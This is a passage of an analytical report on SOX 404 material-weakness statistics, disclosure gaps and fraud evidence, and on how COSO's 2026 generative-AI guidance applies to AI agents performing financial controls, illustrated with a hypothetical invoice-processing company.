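Staffing problems have risen even more steeply. According to KPMG, the share of companies citing a lack of accounting resources or expertise rose from 34% in 2021 to 60% in 2024, and to 73% in its latest study. KPMG blames a shortage of accounting graduates, a wave of retirements, and companies that listed in 2021 and 2022 with small finance departments and now face their first auditor's opinion on controls. Segregation of duties is also among the five leading themes. KPMG gives no exact percentage for it, but only calls a problem a key theme if it affects at least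 20% of the companies with weaknesses.

Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, which continues the Audit Analytics series to fiscal 2025, shows that 83.6% of adverse management reports cited accounting staff and training. The series' latest figure for segregation of duties, for 2024, is 60–65%, with staffing at 73–79%, according to a summary by the accounting firm EY cited in *Your 2026 Audit Committee Agenda* (Ervine, 2026). Segregation therefore remained the second most common problem in the wider population in 2024 and had not declined since 2022.

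### Why one study finds 7% and another 24%

KPMG and Audit Analytics use the same database, but their overall rates differ widely. KPMG's annual figures since 2021 lie between 4% and 9%, while Audit Analytics' rate for 2022 was 24.4%. This is probably because KPMG's population contains few of the smallest companies. In 2022 Audit Analytics counted 1,428 adverse reports among 3,757 from non-accelerated filers. KPMG's 2023 study found only 262 companies with weaknesses, so it cannot have included most of the filers with adverse reports.

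KPMG does not describe its study as limited to larger companies, but its numbers are close to those for companies with an auditor's opinion. KPMG counted 139, 226 and 262 companies with weaknesses in its 2021, 2022 and 2023 studies. Audit Analytics counted 152, 213 and 257 adverse auditor opinions for fiscal 2020, 2021 and 2022. When each KPMG study is matched with the previous fiscal year, the percentages citing IT issues are also within five or six points of each other.

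The gap between large and small companies is wide enough for the mix to explain the difference. In fiscal 2025, Ideagen found adverse rates of 3.8% for large accelerated filers and 37.3% for non-accelerated filers. If a study's population were nine-tenths large accelerated filers and one-tenth non-accelerated, its overall rate would be:

0.9 × 3.8% + 0.1 × 37.3% ≈ 7.2%

With equal numbers of each, it would be about 20.6%. Both examples leave out the middle category, accelerated filers, whose rate in 2022 was 17.7%.

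Small companies are more likely to report a weakness partly because they have fewer people to divide the work among and less money for specialists. Also, an error that would be immaterial at a large company can be material at a small one. The 2022 count of adverse assessments also includes 263 special purpose acquisition companies (which raise money from investors to buy a private business) and other shells. These companies often have almost no staff.

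The recent fall in the overall rate does not mean that small companies have solved these problems. Ideagen attributes about a third of the fall to the collapse in filings by special purpose acquisition companies. In fiscal 2025, 76% of adverse management reports were repeats, the highest share in Ideagen's 20-year series. In KPMG's population, 269 of the 740 companies that disclosed a weakness between 2021 and 2025 did so in more than one year.

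### The control designs that fail

"Too few trained staff" is a cause of control failures, but it doesn't identify which control an agent would have to perform. KPMG's latest study has the best recent evidence on which controls fail, but it doesn't rank them in a single list. The ranking below combines the study's percentages with its descriptions of the most common failures, so the order of adjacent items is approximate.

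| Control design | What companies report | How common it is among KPMG's 238 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Management review | Reviews that are imprecise, late or poorly supervised | The most cited problem in the financial close, an area where 84% had weaknesses |
| User access | Excessive rights, open accounts of former staff, inadequate access reviews | Cited by most companies with weaknesses in systems, which 37% had |
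| Segregation of duties | Conflicting duties or system rights in the same hands | At least 20% |
| Journal-entry review | Poor control over entries in the ledger | 15%, up from 12% a year earlier |
| Account reconciliation | Late or inadequate reconciliations | 11%, up from 7% in 2021 |
| Change management | Poor control over changes to systems | Among the system failures cited, without a percentage |

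This ranking applies mainly to larger companies. At the smallest ones, segregation of duties would rank at or near the top. The ranking also depends on what auditors focus on. A control that auditors test harder will produce more reported failures even if its quality has not changed, and the consultancy Protiviti says the PCAOB and auditors have continued their increased emphasis on management review controls.

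None of these studies tested AI agents, so the claims below about how agents affect each control are inferences from the reported failures and from how the controls work.

An agent is most likely to help with reconciliations. If the invoice company's accountant reconciles the bank account three weeks late because the month-end close takes all their time, an agent could match the ledger with the bank statement every night and leave only the exceptions. Reconciliation problems dropped quickly after the first year of section 404, which suggests that many such failures can be fixed by adding capacity. The agent would still have to match entries correctly, and someone would have to resolve the exceptions.

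Management reviews often lack precision because the reviewer has time to investigate only large differences. An agent could compare every maintenance bill with the contract, the budget and last year's spending, which would allow the manager to lower the threshold for investigation from $50,000 to $1,000. But the lower threshold might produce 300 differences a month instead of ten. The agent could draft an explanation for each, but the manager would still have to judge them. Accepting them unread would improve the documentation and leave the review as weak as before. An agent therefore eases the shortage of time only if its explanations are quick to check.

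An agent's effect on journal entries depends on whether it reviews them or writes them. Suppose the invoice company records 600 manual entries a month and its controller spends ten minutes reviewing each one, or 100 hours in total. An agent that screened all 600 for missing documents and unusual account combinations could let the controller spend that time on the riskiest entries. If the agent drafted entries instead and their number doubled, the existing review bottleneck would get worse, because a full review would take 200 hours, more than one person's working month.

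Agents seem most likely to add to the problem of user access. An agent needs accounts in the systems it uses, often with the right to change data as well as read it. KPMG's companies already struggle to close the accounts of departed employees promptly, and when an agent is no longer used, there is no departure date that prompts the personnel department to tell IT to remove its access. If the invoice company abandons an agent after a three-month trial, the agent's log-in to the supplier file could stay open for years. A separate agent with read-only access could help by comparing the list of active accounts with the payroll and an inventory of approved agents, but only if the company keeps such an inventory.

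Agents also increase the work of change management, since their models, instructions and tools change too. An agent can compare versions and draft test records, which would save a small IT team time. But a company that already lets programmers alter the matching software without approval will probably let someone edit an agent's instructions the same way, and those instructions may be easier to edit than the program.

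Small companies may have the most to gain from using AI agents to segregate duties, but they could easily gain nothing. In an office of three, an agent could compare each new supplier's bank details with independent records before the bookkeeper pays, a check the office could not otherwise afford. But if the bookkeeper also administers the agent, the same person can change its instructions and then send the payment, so the duties are still not divided. KPMG (2024) similarly links scarce resources, poor segregation and IT weaknesses. For the new check to count, the owner or an outside administrator would need to control the agent's settings.

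A shortage of expertise is harder to relieve than a shortage of staff time. An agent can process invoices while the accountants learn the rules on derivatives, and it can draft an analysis of those rules. But a company where nobody can spot an employee's wrong tax calculation couldn't spot an agent's either. Such companies report "training" or "resources" as their weakness, and the 83.6% in Ideagen's latest figures counts them together with companies that only need more staff, so it can't be used to estimate how many weaknesses agents might fix.

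### Has a company blamed AI for a material weakness?

Searches up to early December 2026 found no filing from that year in which a company attributes a material weakness to AI. The prominent cases have older causes. On 4 December, Nvidia disclosed that senior managers had failed to report relationships as its policies required, and that the outcomes of earlier internal reports about a former executive officer had not reached the right people (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*). This weakness is of the same type as the 23 senior-management cases in Ge and McVay's sample. It also shows that one of the largest companies can have a material weakness even though the adverse rate for that group is low.

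The technology services company Kyndryl disclosed material weaknesses earlier in the year, after a review of its cash management practices delayed a quarterly report. It did not restate its accounts, CFO Dive reported.

Companies do discuss AI elsewhere in their filings. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* lists generative AI among the emerging themes in risk factors, the part of an annual report that warns investors what could harm the business. Such a warning can be entirely general, whereas a material weakness is a finding about the company's own controls at a particular date.

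Executives have disclosed more in surveys than in filings. More than a quarter said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company, according to *84% of execs trust AI is accurate, but 26% also say errors* (Gaetano, 2026). This is consistent with the lack of disclosure in filings, because an error in a board presentation may never affect the financial statements, and one that does may be too small to matter or may come from a control that the company repairs before year-end. Some companies may also fail to report weaknesses that they should.

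*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 AI incidents from a public database to 21 listed companies and examined each company's securities filings for the following 12 months. The study coded whether the company disclosed the incident itself, a directly related legal consequence, only a generic risk, or nothing related. These categories concern disclosure of the incident, and a company could describe an incident fully without reporting a weakness in its financial controls.

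AI may already contribute to weaknesses that companies describe without mentioning it. KPMG says that small accounting teams at manufacturers and other product companies are handling large software upgrades to support AI while dealing with unusual transactions. It adds that heavier use of AI requires accounting staff with more technical knowledge of controls. Protiviti, quoted by Ervine, warns that AI-driven layoffs and reorganizations can weaken segregation of duties.

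None of the studies described here publishes a separate count of control failures involving AI. If the invoice company replaced two payables clerks with an agent and left one employee in charge of both the agent and the bank account, the company would probably cite segregation of duties in its filing. If a former contractor used an old log-in to change the agent's instructions, the company would cite user access.

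## What disclosed weaknesses miss and which ones precede fraud

A weakness appears in a company's filings only if someone found it, judged it to be material and reported it. The citation frequencies in the previous section leave out all other weaknesses. Researchers have estimated some of these omissions using audit firms' records and data on companies that later had to correct their accounts. Others have followed companies with disclosed weaknesses to see how often fraud was later discovered.

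### From deficiency to disclosure

Bedard and Graham (2011), in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, used audit firms' private records and found that auditors had detected about three-fourths of unremediated deficiencies, meaning those the company had not yet fixed. The auditors usually found them by testing controls. The figure probably overstates the auditors' share of all discoveries, because a problem that a company finds in March and fixes by December drops out of the count. Problems that nobody found are missing too. Even so, the finding suggests that a company without an auditor's opinion on its controls lacks the party most likely to find problems with them. About one in four such companies disclosed a segregation weakness in 2022, and the share that had one could well be higher.

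Someone must then judge whether each deficiency is a material weakness, and management and the auditor may disagree. If a clerk at the invoice company can both add suppliers and approve small bills, the auditor might argue that this is a material weakness because it exposes $90 million of payments, while management might cite its monthly budget review as a safeguard. If management's view prevails, the company classifies the gap as a significant deficiency and need not disclose it in the annual report.

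Companies fail to report many material weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated (corrected) their published accounts and could be shown to have had a control weakness while those accounts were wrong. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness in that period, and the share fell over time. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective.

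Rice and Weber found that larger companies, companies that needed outside capital and clients of the biggest audit firms were less likely to report a weakness they had. Companies in poor financial health, or with a new auditor or new managers, were more likely to report one. Some of the gap between large and small companies in the published figures may therefore reflect differences in reporting rather than in controls. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not hold for weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

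Companies also have a reason not to disclose weaknesses. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu followed 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Of these, 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, but 314 of the 525 acknowledged one when they restated. So of the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness, 30% did so before restating. Those companies were 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action and 15 to 26% more likely to replace top managers. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

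Auditors miss weaknesses as well. In *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka used the PCAOB's confidential inspection data and traced many unreported weaknesses to auditors who had failed to identify the relevant controls. An auditor could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent. If the auditor doesn't realize that an agent's check of suppliers' bank details is what stops false payments, nobody will test that check.

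Scrutiny also affects how many weaknesses are disclosed. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* recounts that by 2009 both the PCAOB and the SEC had voiced concern that auditors were systematically missing material weaknesses. The share of auditors' reports that were adverse fell from 15.9% in fiscal 2004 to 3.5% in 2010. PCAOB inspectors then began checking whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls, and the share rose to 6.7% by 2016. Audit Analytics attributes part of the rise to the inspections. Controls at these companies may not have changed much in either period.

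### Weaknesses found through errors

Many disclosures start with a mistake in the accounts. According to Audit Analytics, the most common control problem in adverse auditor reports in fiscal 2019 was the need for large or numerous year-end adjustments. These adjustments are symptoms of a control failure. If the auditor discovers in January that the invoice company left $3 million of December bills out of its accounts, they infer that some control failed, and the company reports a weakness. A control that fails without causing a visible error doesn't prompt the auditor to look for a failure. The published rankings therefore overrepresent controls over accounts where errors tend to surface.

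Small companies, by contrast, mostly report weaknesses without having identified an error. Of the 1,064 adverse management reports without an auditor's opinion in fiscal 2019, only 69 cited problems with receivables and cash, the most common accounting issue. A three-person office can see that it has too few people to divide four duties, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Audit Analytics points out that such a weakness does not mean employees are likely to exploit it.

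### What the segregation category contains

Most published figures on segregation come from a category called "Segregations of Duties/Design of Controls (Personnel)". Audit Analytics defines it as mainly covering failures to segregate duties, such as giving a clerk access to both cash receipts and the bank reconciliation. But it also covers other faults in how a company designs controls and assigns people to them, such as letting executives change customer records.

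The category also leaves out some real segregation problems. Audit Analytics codes segregation conflicts in access to computerized accounting records under information technology. If the invoice company gave one agent log-ins to both the supplier file and the bank, a coder could record an IT weakness, a segregation weakness or both, depending on how the company described it. The rise in IT weaknesses since 2021 may therefore include segregation failures that now occur in system access settings rather than in the division of duties among staff.

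The headings also overlap. In KPMG's 2024 study, 43% of the companies with weaknesses cited segregation or design, and the percentages for the five leading themes add up to about 280%. A shortage of accountants often causes both poor segregation and late reconciliations. Counting all three as separate failures overstates the number of underlying problems, and an agent that took over the reconciliations would not fix the shortage.

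### The missing denominator

The percentages in these studies are shares of companies, usually of companies that reported a weakness. Comparing control designs would require knowing how many controls of each design companies operate and how many of those fail, but the filings contain neither number.

Suppose every company operates 20 management reviews, 40 reconciliations and two controls that divide duties. If each control of a given type fails independently with probability *q*, a company with *n* of them has at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

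| Control design | Controls per company | Chance that each one fails | Companies with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 20 | 2% | 33% |
| Account reconciliation | 40 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Segregation of duties | 2 | 6% | 12% |

If companies disclosed every failure in this hypothetical example, they would cite management review most often and segregation of duties least often, even though a segregation control would be three times as likely to fail as a management review and 12 times as likely as a reconciliation. Real data could show the opposite pattern or no pattern.

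This limits what a company can learn from the rankings when it decides where to use an agent. Management review may top the list because companies have so many reviews, because auditors test them hard, or because they fail often. The invoice company's own test records are a better guide, since they show both how many controls it tested and how many failed. But the company has only two controls that divide duties, so it would need many years of tests to estimate a failure rate for that design.

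### Which weaknesses precede fraud

People long disagreed about whether disclosed weaknesses are linked to fraud. Sceptics argued that controls do little against dishonest senior managers, who can override them or collude. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015) tested for a link in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, a working paper that *Auditing* published in 2017. They collected 14,093 auditor opinions on internal control for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007, of which 1,488 (10.6%) were adverse.

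The researchers then looked for frauds that came to light within three years of each opinion. They counted settled class actions over accounting violations, and SEC or Justice Department cases that alleged intent. They found 127 cases, and 115 of them named the chief executive or the chief financial officer. They started the three-year window seven days after the company filed the opinion, to exclude weaknesses that auditors reported because a fraud had just surfaced. The median gap between the opinion and the fraud's revelation was 464 days.

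Of the 127 frauds, 36 (28%) followed an adverse opinion, and the other 91 came with no warning from the auditor. The researchers also paired 1,406 adverse opinions with clean opinions on similar companies. Within three years, a fraud came to light after 2.49% of the adverse opinions and 0.92% of the clean ones. The risk was therefore about 2.7 times as high after an adverse opinion, but still low in absolute terms.

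Companies with disclosed weaknesses scored higher on a measure of misstatement risk that uses only their financial statements, which suggests that they committed more fraud as well as getting caught more often. Disclosure could also attract lawyers and regulators, who then find frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but this does not seem to explain the link between weaknesses and fraud. Donelson and colleagues read the legal filings in all 36 cases and found that only three mentioned the weakness. Dropping those three did not change the result.

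The paper then describes three ways weaknesses and fraud might be connected. A weak control over one account could let a manager falsify that account, which the researchers call a specific opportunity. A weakness that affects the whole company, such as a shortage of competent accountants, could make fraud easier anywhere, which they call a general opportunity. Weaknesses might also just be a sign of managers who care little about honest reporting.

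The results favour the general opportunity explanation. Company-wide weaknesses predicted frauds that were already under way, while weaknesses confined to particular processes or accounts did not. In 27 cases an auditor issued an adverse opinion during an undiscovered fraud, but only five of those cases involved a reported weakness in the area of the fraud. Weaknesses in revenue accounting did not predict fraud, even though most accounting frauds involve revenue. The results also count against the idea that weaknesses are merely a sign of bad managers, because weaknesses did not predict frauds that began later.

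### What the fraud evidence means for segregation of duties

Donelson and colleagues classed eight of Audit Analytics' categories as company-wide, including accounting staff, senior management, internal audit, journal entries and non-routine transactions. Segregation of duties is not one of the eight. If a company's only weakness was that a payables clerk could both add suppliers and approve bills, the study put it in the process-level group, which had no detectable link with fraud.

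The study does not rule out that segregation helps prevent fraud. It did not test the segregation category separately, and its estimate for the process-level group is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about a third of the odds of fraud at companies without a weakness to a little over twice those odds. The frauds in the sample are also mostly misstatements involving top managers. The sample would be unlikely to include a clerk who pays a shell company $4,800 at a time, although stopping that clerk is one of the main reasons to divide duties.

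Segregation weaknesses also fall into both groups. One company in KPMG's 2024 study reported inadequate segregation over "the preparation, approval and posting of manual journal entries". A person who can do all three can alter almost any figure in the accounts, and journal-entry problems are among the eight company-wide categories. The risk of this kind of fraud seems to depend on how much of the company one person's access covers. If the invoice company's agent can only approve maintenance bills, whoever controls its instructions gains an opportunity in one account. A finance chief who can edit those instructions has an opportunity across the company if the agent can also post journal entries for every subsidiary. This is an inference from the study's results, since the study predates such agents, but it suggests that companies should separate control of an agent's settings from senior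 finance roles, starting with the agents that have the widest access.

### Do disclosures still give a warning?

Critics of section 404 see the late disclosures as proof that the reports are of little use. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, Cunningham (2025) told Congress that the reports often serve as post-mortems. According to Center for Audit Quality figures he cited for 2013 to 2022, only 8–26% of control reports that preceded a material restatement named the relevant issue, while 50–60% of companies named it afterwards.

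Defenders reply that companies with disclosed weaknesses are still riskier. Donelson and colleagues describe auditors' opinions as a potential early warning of fraud. They cite a working paper by Feng and Li (2010) in which companies with weaknesses restated more than twice as often as others, even after excluding cases where the restatement had probably prompted the disclosure. The rate of serious restatements was around 3% a year from 2005 to 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025). If a weakness doubled that risk, about 94 of every 100 companies with a weakness would still have no serious restatement in a given year.

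The two sides are partly predicting different things. The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* reports that restating companies are more likely to have control problems, but that the weaknesses managers disclose are "not predictive of restatements". The Center represents auditors, who earn fees from examining controls, so it had little reason to play down the value of control reports. Its finding is consistent with the five matches in 27 fraud cases. A disclosed weakness is a reason to worry about the company but a poor guide to which account or control will fail next.

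The evidence on fraud also comes entirely from auditors' opinions. Most disclosed segregation weaknesses are in management reports that no auditor has examined, and Donelson and colleagues did not test whether those reports predict fraud. If the SEC adopts its proposal to exempt more companies from section 404(b), many companies that now get an auditor's opinion will have only a management report, for which there is no evidence of an early warning.

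## COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI

On 23 February 2026, COSO published guidance on applying its 2013 framework to generative AI, having published similar guidance for software robots in 2024. The 2013 framework doesn't mention AI agents, and the law and the audit standards leave companies to work out how an agent could perform a financial control. The 2026 guidance is not binding, and KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes it as neither a new framework nor an update to the 2013 one. But companies and their auditors already use that framework, so the guidance is likely to influence how they apply it to AI.

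### How companies learned to control software robots

Robotic process automation uses programs that operate other software as a clerk would, by clicking and typing. At the invoice company, a robot might open each approved invoice and copy the number, date and amount into the ledger. Business staff can build such robots without the IT department, and some companies lost track of the robots they had. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) describes growing numbers of robots without oversight, security gaps, and staff forgetting how to do the work themselves.

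COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI treats robots much like other company software. Under the guidance, a company keeps an inventory of every robot that runs unattended, with its purpose, location, version and the people responsible for it. Robots must follow the company's usual rules on access and authentication. Anyone who wants to change a robot submits a formal request, and the company tests and approves the change before using it. The people who develop and test a change must not also put it into production. Auditors must be able to retrace and reproduce whatever an unattended robot did.

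This works because robots follow fixed logic, so an auditor can tell how a robot behaves from the version number in the inventory. Segregation is also fairly simple because the robot makes no judgments of its own. The company mainly has to separate the people who write the robot's instructions from those who release them.

### Eight capability types

Eulerich and Wood also worked on the 2026 guidance, with three other authors. COSO says in it that generative AI needs controls beyond those for robots. Its output is probabilistic and can be "confidently wrong". Models, prompts and reference data change often, and a small error can spread through thousands of transactions. COSO therefore tells companies to treat AI output as a claim that needs validation. It also tells them to ask first whether simpler technology would do. The invoice company could leave exact matches to its existing software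 and give an agent only the invoices that a fixed rule can't handle, such as one for "120 units" when the order was for "12 boxes of 10".

COSO sorts uses of generative AI by what the system does, because product names change too quickly to be useful. The table applies COSO's eight types to the invoice company.

| Capability type | Possible use at the invoice company | A risk COSO lists |
|---|---|---|
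| Data extraction and ingestion | Read the amount and bank account on a scanned invoice | The model invents or misreads a field |
| Data transformation and integration | Convert suppliers' units into one format | Mapping errors corrupt records unnoticed |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Match invoices to orders and post the results | Thresholds loosen until too much runs automatically |
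| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Run the whole process and send exceptions to an approver | Routing rules break segregation of duties |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Estimate bills that have not arrived by year-end | Reviewers trust the output too much |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Scan payments for duplicates | Staff get so many alerts that they miss real problems |
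| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarize the payment terms in a supply contract | The summary omits sources or uses old ones |
| Human–AI collaboration | Answer a clerk's questions in a chat window | Staff use answers that nobody has verified |

AI agents belong to the fourth type, workflow orchestration, but an agent often does several types of work. COSO's example of a "reconciliation agent" does transaction processing. An agent that reads an invoice, matches it, asks the warehouse about a missing receipt and posts the result needs the controls for extraction, processing and orchestration. KPMG warns that a company can miss problems at the handoffs between capabilities if it examines each one separately. For example, the agent might read an amount in euros correctly but pass it to the matching step as dollars.

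### When management relies on AI

How much evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on AI when management depends on the AI's output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control is well designed or works.

COSO uses journal entries to illustrate when management is relying on AI. Management is relying on it if the AI matches entries to their supporting documents and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. Management is not relying on it if the AI only suggests matches, and the control owner repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review.

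A person's approval does not by itself prevent reliance on the agent. The invoice company's manager still relies on it unless they open the order, receipt and invoice and compare them.

BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that reliance also makes IT general controls more important. Suppose someone edits the prompt so that the agent ignores differences in quantity. A manager who repeats the matching would notice them, but if the manager reads only the agent's conclusion, the company depends on its controls over who can edit the prompt.

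COSO's example treats a company as not relying on the agent if someone repeats the match on a sample, but it sets no minimum sample size. The invoice company's manager could check 25 of 100,000 matches, find no errors and classify the agent as an assistant, which requires less evidence. The company would still rely on the agent for the other 99,975 matches, and the error rate could be as high as 8.8% (at 90% confidence).

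BDO's paraphrase of the definition partly closes this gap. Under it, reliance exists when management uses AI output in performing a control without "sufficiently re-performing or independently validating" the work, and a sample of 25 might not be sufficient. But the paraphrase is narrower than COSO's definition in another respect. Suppose an internal auditor uses an AI tool to check whether 40 paid invoices carry the right approvals. COSO's definition covers the tool's output because it is evidence that the approval control works, but BDO's version might not, because the tool plays no part in approving invoices. A company that adopts BDO's version could therefore keep too little evidence about the AI it uses for testing.

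### The evidence that reliance requires

A company that relies on AI must document the prompt, configuration and model version. It also needs to have a clear rationale for its sampling, record how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. For uses with a significant impact, COSO suggests an AI "bill of materials" that also covers the model's settings and any add-ons.

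For the pump-seal invoice, this might mean keeping the order, receipt and bill that the agent read, its conclusion, and the versions of the model and prompt it used. If a clerk overrode the conclusion, the record would include the clerk's name and reason. An auditor could then establish in February what happened to the invoice in June.

The auditor might still get a different answer from the agent, even with the same version. COSO appears to allow for this. In its robot guidance, it requires activities that auditors can reproduce, whereas in the 2026 guidance it asks companies to keep enough information to assess "output similarity". It does not define how similar two answers must be. For an invoice match, the obvious test is whether both runs reach the same decision to post or hold, but there is no such simple test for an explanation of a year-end estimate.

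EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* interprets the documentation requirement to mean that records of AI-assisted judgments must exist within the reporting period in which the company relies on them. COSO's text sets no such deadline, but EY's interpretation is safer to follow because a company that did not log the agent's prompt in June may be unable to reconstruct it the following February. Deloitte similarly advises management to agree early with its auditors on what evidence will be sufficient.

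### Who may configure, approve and route

COSO's main rule on segregation of duties is that people who can configure the AI should not approve or review its output. Otherwise, a payables supervisor could configure the agent to accept invoices without delivery receipts and then approve the invoices it accepted.

In COSO's guidance, configuration includes the main prompt, thresholds, rules for transforming data and the connections through which the system retrieves information. If the agent checks bills against a price list, anyone who can switch the agent to a different list can change which bills pass. For automated posting, COSO tells companies to lock the configuration and require several parties to approve changes. It does not say how many parties, who they should be or whether all of them must be people.

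Agents that direct work can also create segregation conflicts while they run. COSO tells companies to test routing with unusual scenarios, simulate changes before they go live, and count the conflicts that occur. In one of its examples, an AI system sends an audit file to a junior employee because someone mislabelled the employee's expertise. The company then adds a second check before the system routes high-risk or SOX-related files.

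At the invoice company, suppose the maintenance manager is on leave and the buyer who ordered the pump seals has temporary authority to approve maintenance bills. An agent looking for the fastest approver could send the seal invoice to that buyer, who would then have both ordered the seals and approved the bill. The buyer holds both roles legitimately, so a check of their permissions might not reveal a problem. The company has to test the route of this invoice, for example with a rule that nobody may approve an order they placed. According to Uniqus, one of the assumptions that agents upset is that roles can enforce segregation of duties.

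These rules mostly concern the people around the agent. COSO does not say whether one agent may both prepare and approve a transaction, or whether splitting the work between two agents counts as segregation. KPMG's paper on agents is more direct, warning that an automated workflow can combine previously separate roles in a single process. It adds that one agent may accept another's faulty output because checking that output is not part of its task. A company could therefore separate its configurators from its reviewers, as COSO asks, and still have nobody who questions the match itself.

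### Automatic posting at the invoice company

COSO's most detailed example of AI acting without prior approval is a reconciliation agent that posts entries. The agent may post a match only if its confidence score exceeds a validated threshold and the match triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to review it. Several parties must approve any change to the threshold, and the change must be logged. After entries are posted, the company samples the results and monitors the agent for changes in behaviour.

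The confidence score is the system's rating of its own match. A company cannot assume that 95% of matches scored 0.95 are right unless it has checked this against known answers. In this hypothetical example, the invoice company has checked its scores against past invoices and expects the following results over a year of 250 working days.

| Threshold | Posted automatically | Error rate among those | Wrong matches posted | Invoices for people to review each day |
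|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50,000 | 0.05% | 25 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 80,000 | 0.2% | 160 | 80 |
| 0.90 | 90,000 | 0.4% | 360 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 halves the daily queue but more than doubles the number of wrong matches. A payables manager with a backlog has a reason to want the change, so someone else should have to agree to it. The controller, who is responsible for the accounts, would be a sensible choice.

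COSO calls for sampling after the change but does not specify which invoices to sample. The sample should come from the invoices affected by the change. The 10,000 invoices that now post automatically contain 200 of the errors, a rate of 2%. A random sample of 25 from this group has about a 40% chance of including an error, compared with less than 10% for a random sample of 25 from all 90,000 invoices.

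The guidance also does not say what makes a threshold "validated", so a company could use the term after testing only 25 matches. To be 90% confident that no more than 0.2% of its automatic postings are wrong, the invoice company would need to test about 1,150 randomly chosen matches above the threshold and find no errors.

### A confident but wrong match

The threshold does not catch errors that the agent scores with high confidence. Suppose the company orders 240 pump seals at $40 each, and the warehouse receives 120. The supplier bills $4,800 for the delivery, then mistakenly sends a second bill for $4,800 under a new invoice number. The agent misreads the delivery note as showing all 240 seals, matches the second bill to the rest of the order and scores the match at 0.98. The supplier, price and total all agree with the order, so the agent posts the bill and the company pays for seals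 it has not received.

Nobody reviews this match before payment, because the review queue contains only low scores and policy exceptions. COSO also recommends extra review when confidence falls too low, but this score is high. The bank reconciliation shows no difference, since the payment left the bank and the ledger records it correctly. The monthly budget review covers only differences above $50,000, so it misses the mistake too. The mistake may surface when the other 120 seals arrive and the supplier bills for them, because nothing will be left on the order to match that invoice.

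Sampling might catch it earlier, but if 160 of 80,000 automatic postings are wrong matches, a random sample of 25 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Checking 25 a month for a year raises the chance to about 45%.

The other condition for posting in COSO's example, that the match triggers no policy exception, is the more effective safeguard. The company could program a fixed rule that blocks any bill for more units than the warehouse has recorded as received. The rule would read the warehouse's count of 120 directly from the inventory system and stop the second bill regardless of the agent's confidence. Much of the example's protection therefore depends on rules it does not describe, because COSO leaves companies to decide what counts as a policy exception.

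The guidance includes an illustrative case in which an outside comparison caught this type of error. An accounting team used AI to record expected expenses based on past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model stopped recording the monthly expense. The team found the omission when it compared actual and expected figures at month-end, but closing the books took longer and the error contributed to an adjustment the next month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller review the model's logic at every close.

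The agent COSO describes posts accounting entries, which a company can reverse. If an invoice match also releases the payment, the company may not get the money back. COSO tells companies to consider the effect of an error, how fast the harm spreads and how hard it is to detect. A threshold that is good enough for posting entries may therefore be too low for releasing payments.

### Human review and second models

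COSO asks for human corroboration in proportion to risk, ranging from repeating all of the AI's work to sampling exceptions. It lists four other methods that companies can combine with human review: tests on cases with known answers, comparison with other models, monitoring of outputs for anomalies, and review by a third party.

Multi-model validation is COSO's term for checking the AI's output against independent AI models or a fixed algorithm. In the pump-seal example, a second model might read the delivery note correctly, and the mismatch would send the bill to a person. If the second model made the same mistake as the first, their outputs would match and the bill would go through. FEI, an association of senior finance executives, recommends a similar check by an independent "challenger" model in its own framework, written by controllers and chief accounting officers from large companies.

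COSO gives no test of independence, so a company could use models from two vendors, two versions from one vendor, or the same model with two prompts, and call any of these independent. A fixed algorithm avoids much of this difficulty because a program that compares unit counts doesn't interpret the delivery note. But it can check only what the company can express as a rule, and the invoice company bought an agent partly to handle cases it couldn't write rules for.

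COSO also does not specify when a second model can replace a person. It presents the methods as options and says the right combination depends on the risks, the control's objective, the complexity of the system and the other controls in place. *AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026) gives a more definite scheme from the accounting firm Crowe. Under this scheme, a person approves each output before use for high-risk work such as manual journal entries and fair value estimates. For moderate-risk work, including reconciliations, people monitor the process and step in when there are exceptions. For low-risk work such as data extraction, the AI operates within set rules and people review its output periodically.

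### May an agent perform a control?

COSO never explicitly says that an AI agent may perform controls, and its wording supports either reading. It calls for "competent personnel" to perform control activities and for qualified reviewers to approve important judgments. Where the stakes are high, it suggests keeping AI assistance separate from the authoritative decision. But it also allows "human or automated" validation of changes to AI systems, and it suggests measuring the percentage of "auto-approved transactions" that comply with the rules.

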